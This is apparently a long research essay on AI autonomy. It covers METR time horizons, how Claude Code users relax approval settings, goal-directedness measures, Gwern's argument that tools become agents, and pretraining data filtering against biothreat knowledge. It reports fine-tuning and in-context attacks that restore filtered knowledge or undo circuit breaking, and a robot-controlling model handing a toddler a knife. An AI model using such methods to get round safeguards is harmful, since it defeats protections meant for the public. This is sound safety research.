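Suppose that β is 0.6 and the 50 per cent horizon is 10 hours. The 80 per cent horizon is then about 2 hours, the 99 per cent horizon about 3 minutes, and the 10 per cent horizon about 127 hours. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. An employer who needs dependable work would care about the 99 per cent horizon, but someone judging whether a system is passive should consider the 10 per cent horizon, because a person who wants to misuse an agent may be content with one success in ten attempts.

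Running a model again helps more on some tasks than others. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with those.

#### The values in 2026

Time horizons have grown very quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the newer model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks long enough to test it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

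*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

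Aguirre may have counted GPT-4 as passive because it was too unreliable, which is consistent with its time horizon of 4 minutes. That reasoning would not justify counting a model with a one-week horizon as passive.

#### How far to trust the horizon

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. METR (2026) put the usual uncertainty in a horizon at a factor of two in either direction. Reasonable alternatives to its curve lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent and raised their 80 per cent horizons by up to 100 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human timings, which METR's analysis treats as exact. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either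 direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

METR's curve assumes that a task gets steadily harder for an AI system each time its length for a person doubles. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all 26 systems in their data, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

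The tasks also differ from most real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while employees draw on earlier conversations and knowledge of a project, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer. Faisal describes one of the more open-ended tasks in the November suite, in which models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. None of the results was good enough, though METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

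*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google.

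That is a serious objection to using METR's chart to forecast the automation of whole jobs, but it is less reassuring about danger. A system that is poor at choosing a research direction could still be able to do harm on its own. Breaking into a computer has a checkable result, much like the tasks in METR's suite, and GLM 5.3 compromised Firefox without human input.

A short time horizon, even if measured perfectly, would not limit the total harm an agent could do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent with a one-hour horizon could still send fraudulent messages to a thousand people, one after another. The length of a task also doesn't indicate how serious its consequences could be. For example, launching missiles in response to the false alarm of 1980 would have taken only a moment.

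### What users allow

A model's horizon doesn't show how much freedom people give it in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied that freedom using data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, and it measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

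The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, while the product itself improved. The longest turns have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled or people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

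People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code users have to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with about 750. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users no longer checking every step and instead watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the figures do not measure how closely anyone was watching or whether the interruptions came in time to prevent a mistake.

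The data from other companies' agents are broader but less detailed, because Anthropic could see only individual actions rather than whole sessions. In a sample of 998,481 actions, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex, such as finding unknown security flaws or writing a compiler, where errors may be hardest to spot. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see reviews its customers did elsewhere.

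Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". As evidence, it cites METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is the time a person would need, while the agent's 99.9th percentile turn ran for about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers can't be compared directly, since an agent that works five times as fast as a person could do more than three hours of human work in a 42-minute turn.

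Better evidence comes from the company's staff. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They had evidently been supervising more than they needed to, at least for that work. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 found average use of 20 hours a week.

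### Goal-directedness

None of these measures shows whether a system pursues a goal. An agent could run for hours by following a script, and a model that only answers questions might still choose its answers to bring about a particular outcome. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on the idea that behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that assuming a goal helps to predict it.

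Their method takes a candidate goal, in the form of a utility function U that assigns a value to each outcome. It then considers policies that favour actions with higher utility but are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice among n actions, these policies have the form

π(a) ∝ exp(β U(a))

where a larger β means a more consistent pursuit of the goal (this β is unrelated to the slope of METR's curve). The measure finds the β that best predicts what the system does and compares the result with blind guessing:

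G = max over β of E[log₂ π(a) − log₂(1/n)]

For example, a robot might repeatedly choose between two doors, one of which hides its charger. If it picks the charger's door half the time, assuming that it wants the charger doesn't help to predict its choice, and G is 0. If it picks that door 80 per cent of the time, G is about 0.28 bits. If it always does, G is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. These amounts add up over a sequence of decisions.

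The score depends heavily on which goals the tester considers. If a goal may refer to the action itself, any perfectly predictable machine gets the highest score, since moving its hands would count as a clock's goal. If the list of goals is too short, a system that pursues an unlisted one may look aimless. A low score therefore shows only that the system did not pursue the listed goals in the situations observed.

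In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) took a more practical approach, measuring how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given. They tested models separately on parts of a task, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan, and used the results to estimate how well each model could do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully. They compared this estimate with the model's actual result. Most of the models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of full goal-directedness. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference.

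This result separates goal-directedness from capability, because a model can have the skills for a task and fail to use them. It is weak evidence of safety, since further training might teach the model to use those skills. The experiments also used goals that the testers supplied, and did not examine whether a model had any of its own.

### One coding agent on three scales

Claude Code in early 2026 shows how far the three verdicts on autonomy can diverge.

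| Quantity | Result for Claude Code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Role the design gives the user | about level 2 by default, level 3 or 4 with automatic approval | fairly low, unless the user changes a setting |
| What the model could finish alone | 50 per cent horizon of nearly 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours with Opus 4.6 | high |
| What users allow | median turn of about 45 seconds, one turn in a thousand over about 42 minutes | low for most turns, much higher for a few |

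The level is a matter of judgement. With the default settings, the user approves each action, can work on the same files and can take over at any time, which fits the collaborator role. With automatic approval, the agent leads the work and the user mostly answers questions or interrupts. Cihon and colleagues' attributes put the same design at the higher level for actions, because the agent can run code on the user's own machine, but at the lower level for human involvement, because the user approves each action by default.

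Claude Code's default settings arguably keep a person involved and in control, as Aguirre's definition of "passive" requires. But a user can undo this with a modest change, turning off approvals, and the model can then do work that would take a person hours. So anyone who claims that a system is passive in Aguirre's sense has to establish an upper bound on what its model could finish alone.

The designed role can support the more limited claim that autonomy is low in the system as deployed, provided that something outside the user's control keeps the approval step in place. Usage figures can't support even this claim, because they describe what most people choose to do. Someone may still run an agent unsupervised for a day when the median is 45 seconds.

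Such a bound has to specify the kinds of task and the success rate as well as the opponent's resources. For example, a developer might claim that nobody with $10,000 to spend could make a model succeed on more than one in twenty hacking tasks that take an expert an hour. A published 50 per cent horizon is not such a bound, because it leaves out tasks the model completes less than half the time and reflects only the scaffolds METR tried. If Nguyen and Fithian are right about the flat part of the curve, a horizon limit of 5 or 10 minutes would leave very little margin, because a slightly better scaffold could raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30.

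## Whether capability, generality and autonomy can be separated

Leaving out one property is only worthwhile if developers can keep the other two high without it. Aguirre expects this to be difficult because large increases in one tend to raise the others. Benchmark scores give his view some support, though they only show how abilities have correlated in the models companies chose to build.

### One factor behind many scores

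Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across 15 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. People's scores on different cognitive tests are less closely correlated, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024).

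That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the models come from different years. If psychologists tested people aged 5 to 25, the older people would do better at nearly everything, so all the tests would correlate strongly. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart rank in a similar order on almost any test.

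Another method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first such component accounted for about half the variation and had positive weights throughout. If *k* benchmarks all correlated equally at *r*, the first component's share would be

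r + (1 − r)/k

so a share of one half corresponds to an average correlation slightly below 0.5, about the same as for people. This analysis left out benchmarks from before 2023, which may have narrowed the range of models.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found in 2024 that a few components account for most of the differences between language models' scores. Researchers disagree about how many there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one of which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and the other only one.

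Epoch AI's second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but it has a plausible interpretation. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was at the other end. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on agentic coding, so the component may reflect what the company chose to train its models to do.

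Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. A developer in the contingent world could build a narrow system by not working on the other abilities, whereas in the deep world they would come anyway. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence.

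### Training a network for one skill

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied the question by trying to build narrow networks. They began with an artificial puzzle about parity, which is whether a set of bits (0s and 1s) contains an odd or even number of 1s.

Each input has 64 task bits and 4 control bits. Each control bit stands for a simple skill, which is finding the parity of 4 particular task bits. The network has to learn which 4 from examples with the right answers. When all the control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 of these task bits, and finding it is the composite skill.

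Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple skills and the composite one, and 27 learned the composite skill within 2 billion examples, most of them in under 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite skill alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

The reason is that a parity guess using only 15 of the right 16 bits does no better than chance, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that has learned the simple skills only needs to combine four answers, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that it does so in its second layer. Networks with one hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to give the network as many weights as the deeper one did not help.

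So a developer may need to train a network broadly to produce a narrow skill, and would then have to narrow the network down. Michaud and colleagues caution that the puzzle is contrived, and that self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The training was also only modestly broad, since the simple skills are parts of the composite one. By analogy, a virology model might need to learn chemistry, but the experiment is not evidence that it would need to learn hacking.

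#### Cutting a broad network down

A developer can try to narrow a finished network by pruning it, which means removing the parts that the desired task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues gave each neuron *g* an ablation score:

s(g) = | average loss with g − average loss without g |

The loss here measures the network's errors on examples of the desired task. They removed the lowest-scoring neurons first, then briefly trained what was left to repair the damage.

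They tried this on networks that had learned two separate composite skills, each built from its own three simple skills. After pruning as much as they could without losing the first skill, they could often recover part of the second with a little training, because some neurons contributed to both. The overlap depended on the random numbers at the start of training, and in some networks pruning did remove the second skill.

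A method called group lasso worked better. It trains the network further on the desired task while minimising

L + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θᵢ²)

where *L* is the loss, θᵢ are the weights attached to neuron *g*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's pull towards zero does not weaken as a neuron's weights shrink, so neurons that contribute little to the task tend to disappear altogether. After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons and could not recover the second skill at any level of pruning.

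They then moved to handwritten digits, starting with a network of 2,400 hidden neurons that was 98.7 per cent accurate. They wanted a small network that recognised even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning the large network took fewer examples than training a small one from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs. Only pruning consistently produced a network with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

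The last experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight language model, and the desired task was predicting Python code. Removing each component in turn to test its effect would have taken too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from the gradient, which measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. As before, pruning the model and then training it further on Python needed less data than distillation or training from scratch.

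Yet removing components at random worked about as well as choosing them. In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. By the time the version with chosen removals had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, the version with random removals had reached 1.301. They take this as a sign that Python knowledge is spread across the network. But their estimates of the effects of removing channels had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true effects, compared with 0.80 for neurons, so the chosen removals may have been close to random.

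Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the digit and language models outside the desired task, which is the most important limitation for safety. The pruned Llama may have kept much of its knowledge of history or chemistry. If random removals do as well as chosen ones, there is little reason to expect that pruning removed the unwanted knowledge in particular. A developer who wants to remove only one dangerous field has the more modest option of filtering it out of the training data.

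### General models in specialised fields

Even if narrow systems are possible, developers may stop building them if general ones perform better. Robotics is a good place to look for this because robots have traditionally relied on dedicated models. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, people typically train such a model by remotely guiding the robot through a task hundreds of times.

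Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. But across all the models, only 5 of 90 attempts ended with a dish in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

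The test did not include dedicated robot models, but other researchers have compared GPT-6 Astra with such models. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), Zhou, Hou and colleagues found that Astra succeeded in 83.5 per cent of trials on a benchmark of simulated arm tasks, while three dedicated models scored between 83.9 and 85.5 per cent. Astra succeeded in only 11.1 per cent of trials on tasks that required precise rotation and alignment. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), Astra beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks.

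Astra did better in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), where it could study the demonstrations that dedicated models normally train on. It matched or beat the best published results on most of 12 benchmarks. On real robots, without demonstrations, it picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. In the humanoid study, a 30-second run took 250 calls to the model at an average of about 40 seconds each, so the simulation had to pause for nearly three hours in total. Specialised robots already carry passengers (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*), and a self-driving car cannot wait 40 seconds for its next instruction. AlphaFold, the other familiar example of a strong narrow system, does not need to respond so quickly.

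An AI system can therefore be highly capable without being general in fields that have plenty of their own data and a fixed form of input and output, such as driving, Go and protein structures. This is harder for work such as research or management, which draws on many fields at once. Nobody has yet shown that a developer can take a strong general model and reduce it to one strong skill. General models have also become good enough at robotics to weaken the commercial case for narrow models, even though the general ones are still slow and clumsy.

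### Time horizons and general capability

Autonomy, meaning what a model could finish alone, seems to follow general capability closely. Epoch AI used its capability index to predict METR's time horizons, and the news site Aigazine reports an R² of 0.92, meaning the index accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in horizons. Single benchmarks usually predicted horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A few did better than the combined score, but they had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so this was probably chance.

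Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because both measures have risen over time and Nguyen and Fithian describe the time horizon as a measure of a model's capability at software tasks. A high correlation between two measures of capability is weak evidence of whether a model will act without being asked. But it suggests that a developer who makes a general model better at answering difficult questions should expect it to get better at long tasks too.

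Models of the same generation can differ in how well they do agentic work relative to their general capability. Epoch AI's index predicted time horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but METR measured nearly five hours for Claude. This difference is within METR's usual uncertainty of a factor of two, though it also fits Anthropic's focus on agentic work. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 69 per cent on a test of business workflows, the highest of any model, but R&D World reports that it came third on the same firm's general index.

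Suppose a developer could halve a model's time horizon without making it less capable in other ways. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, the next generation of models would make up the difference in that time.

### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will replace "tool AIs", which only provide information, with "agent AIs", which act.

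Part of the argument against separating capability from autonomy is economic. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make it at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if human oversight causes half the delay in a trading program, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, the human players once chose most of the moves, but as the programs improved, human mistakes increasingly decided the games. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that companies are making AI more agentic because their users want it.

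Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. It can be better when acting helps it learn, because it can decide which data to collect, try something and observe the result. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves and then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

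The proof concerns the best possible agent and leaves out costs and risks. Gwern concedes that an agent needs enough data to learn when not to act. Gwern also defines action very broadly, including a network's choice of which part of an image to examine. A system can do that and still be passive in Aguirre's sense. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a Go board, and the finished program could do nothing elsewhere. These examples show that acting during training can raise capability, but not that a capable system must be able to act in the world.

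The growth of reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, supports the weaker claim. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, including its own index and METR's time horizons, apparently because of these models. But language models acquire much of their knowledge in pretraining, by predicting a fixed body of text. The Scientist AI proposal tries to build on prediction without adding goals.

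*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tests more directly whether acting and observing the results improves performance. In its robot experiments, it combines GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, a dedicated robot model, on a set of simulated tasks.

| Arrangement | Success, per cent | Tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9 | none |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8 | 0.4 |
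| Astra controls the arm alone | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| π0.5 proposes moves and Astra reviews them four at a time | 25.8 | 2.8 |
| π0.5 proposes moves and Astra reviews them two at a time, after studying demonstrations | 54.2 | 19.3 |

Astra was far more useful when it could see and correct what the arm was about to do than when it only set subgoals. Gwern's argument predicts this, but part of the difference comes from π0.5's poor performance on these tasks. No person reviewed the moves in any arrangement, so the experiment shows that feedback is valuable but not that an AI system has to be the one to use it.

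Astra's slowness also gives some support to the opposing view, which Gwern attributes to the researcher Eric Drexler, that narrow tools will outcompete general systems economically. On one benchmark, Astra succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time, but each attempt took nearly an hour. A factory that repeats one task all day would do better to buy a cheap, fast, specialised machine.

Even a system that only gives advice may lead to more autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool itself is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act.

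Capability and autonomy are easy to separate in a narrow system such as AlphaFold, which cannot carry out a many-step task. A developer can keep autonomy low in a highly capable general model by restricting what the system may do, but the model tends to retain the ability to complete long tasks. Gwern's economic argument gives users a reason to remove the restrictions, especially where speed matters and mistakes do little harm.

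### Generality and autonomy

Autonomy does not require much generality, as robotic lawn mowers show. Michaud and colleagues suggest that operating autonomously in the wider world takes a large breadth of skills, which would make a narrow system safer because it could not cope outside its own domain. That protection shrinks as the domain gets larger, as with self-driving cars, which have to deal with far more kinds of situation than lawn mowers do.

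Generality without autonomy is harder to achieve, because a general model can write programs. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), which concerns robot control, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to connect to a robot, send it 30 position targets a second and enforce safety stops. It then controlled the robot's arms in bursts of one to three seconds. People had to write that software for earlier systems. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that OpenAI had promoted Astra mainly for computer use, but within weeks of its release an employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. A model that can write such programs needs only permission and a connection to start acting, so a developer who wants it to stay passive has to control both.

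A developer could instead accept generality and autonomy and give up capability, for example by using a small model. This is technically easy, since small models can already run in the same scaffolds as large ones, but it does not make the system harmless. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models control of a simulated robot in everyday situations designed to expose failures. The models were nearly always harmless when they answered written questions about the same situations. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

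## Leaving a domain out of pretraining

A developer can try to keep one dangerous field out of a general model from the start, instead of narrowing the model to a single skill. The usual method is data filtering, which removes text about the target domain before or during pretraining. The developer first labels the training corpus, normally with a small classifier because a corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents. The developer then removes the flagged text, trains the model on the rest, and compares it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full corpus. The filtered model should do much worse in the target domain and about as well in the others.

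A classifier that filters pretraining data misses some target text, which the model then learns from, and flags some harmless text, which deprives the model of useful knowledge.

Researchers test the effect of leaving a domain out by asking the model questions or by computing its loss on text from each domain. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A higher loss on medical articles means the model knows less about medicine.

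### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. They relied on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as dual-use virology. Experts wrote the questions to be close to dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. WMDP-Bio also comes with 24,453 documents on the same topics.

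The filter had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 documents to make a blocklist. Any document in the corpus with at least two of those terms then went to a classifier, which determined whether it was about the target domain. More than 90 per cent of documents never reached the classifier, so the filter used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For both main filtered models, the team filtered the data for the first 500 billion tokens with the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents. The filtering differed for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised text. The strong filter again removed every document the blocklist flagged (9.36 per cent), while the weak filter used the classifier to choose which documents to remove (4.96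 per cent).

O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the WMDP-Bio test before using it on their models. Choosing the longest answer got 46 per cent of the questions right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and their general knowledge showed no decline.

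The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP-Bio documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles was enough to undo one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

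This resistance is impressive only by comparison. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not a large amount, and that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. Four attacks took them about 17 hours on two H200 chips. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one attack costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may cost more, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

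An attacker may not need to fine-tune a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning the model and also including the abstract in the prompt.

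### Filtering tokens

Removing whole documents from the training data also discards text outside the target domain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medicine out of language models while preserving biology. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of the corpus, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77 per cent of all documents contained some medical tokens, so a document filter also missed a lot of medical text.

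They therefore filtered individual tokens. They labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. A token was labelled medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features in an existing large model, or if it was next to a medical token and activated one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels, because running the large model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute.

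A developer can use such labels for loss masking or removal. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model does not see them. Removal was more effective, though it leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the results as a compute slowdown. Suppose that a filtered model takes computation C_f to train and ends up with a certain loss on medical text. If an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with computation C_b, then

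slowdown = C_f / C_b

At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. In these experiments, the amount of training text grew in proportion to the number of weights, so computation grew roughly with the square of that number. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model about √7,000 ≈ 84 times smaller. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million weights would.

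The filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell only slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects. When Rathi and Radford asked a chat version of the loss-masked model how adults get botulism, the answer was "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media". Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started only after 40 per cent of training. Adding a few errors to accurate labels also weakened it considerably. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by flagging more text, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

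### Confining a domain to removable parts

Another approach keeps the target text in the corpus but has a chosen part of the network learn it, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this method, which blocks some weight changes during training. Which changes it blocks depends on the text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called Selective Gradient Masking. It sets aside a few neurons and attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another) in every layer, and treats text differently depending on its label.

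| Label | Set-aside part | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| target domain | learns | takes part but does not change |
| retained domains | switched off | learns |
| none | learns | learns |

The method can handle unlabelled target text. Once the set-aside part of the model starts to specialise in the target domain, unlabelled text from that domain mostly changes the same part. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the set-aside part, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish text.

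They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. For the same performance on other subjects, the model did worse on biology than one trained without the biology articles, and worse than one trained with a stricter filter that also removed chemistry, medicine and environmental articles. Restoring the lost knowledge took fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for the stricter filter and seven times as many as for unlearning after pretraining. But the method made learning about other subjects roughly 5 per cent less efficient.

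Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with separate small, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could turn on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. For five combinations of knowledge, this method took a fifth of the computation needed to train five models on filtered data, and it removed the domains about as well. Its results stayed close to those of filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights.

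The modular model did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. The filtered models then contained as much knowledge of the omitted domains as an unfiltered model did after 85 per cent of its training. For the modular model the figure was 60 per cent, which is still a lot for domains that are supposed to be absent.

Modules also create a risk that filtering avoids, because turning a module back on restores the ability without any training. A developer who publishes the weights has to delete the dangerous modules first and keep the complete version secure. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

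### Suppressing a domain during pretraining

Filtering withholds examples of the target domain but does not make the domain harder to learn later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to do both. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the top ones, which made up 20 per cent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used the most medical of the removed documents for one step of gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

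To test the result, they fine-tuned each model on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until its loss on other PubMed articles matched that of an unfiltered model. The table shows how many million tokens this took. RMU is an unlearning method they applied to the filtered model after pretraining.

| Weights, millions | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ document filtering |
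|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, even though Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression for the largest model to protect its general performance. Performance fell somewhat in biology but hardly at all in other subjects.

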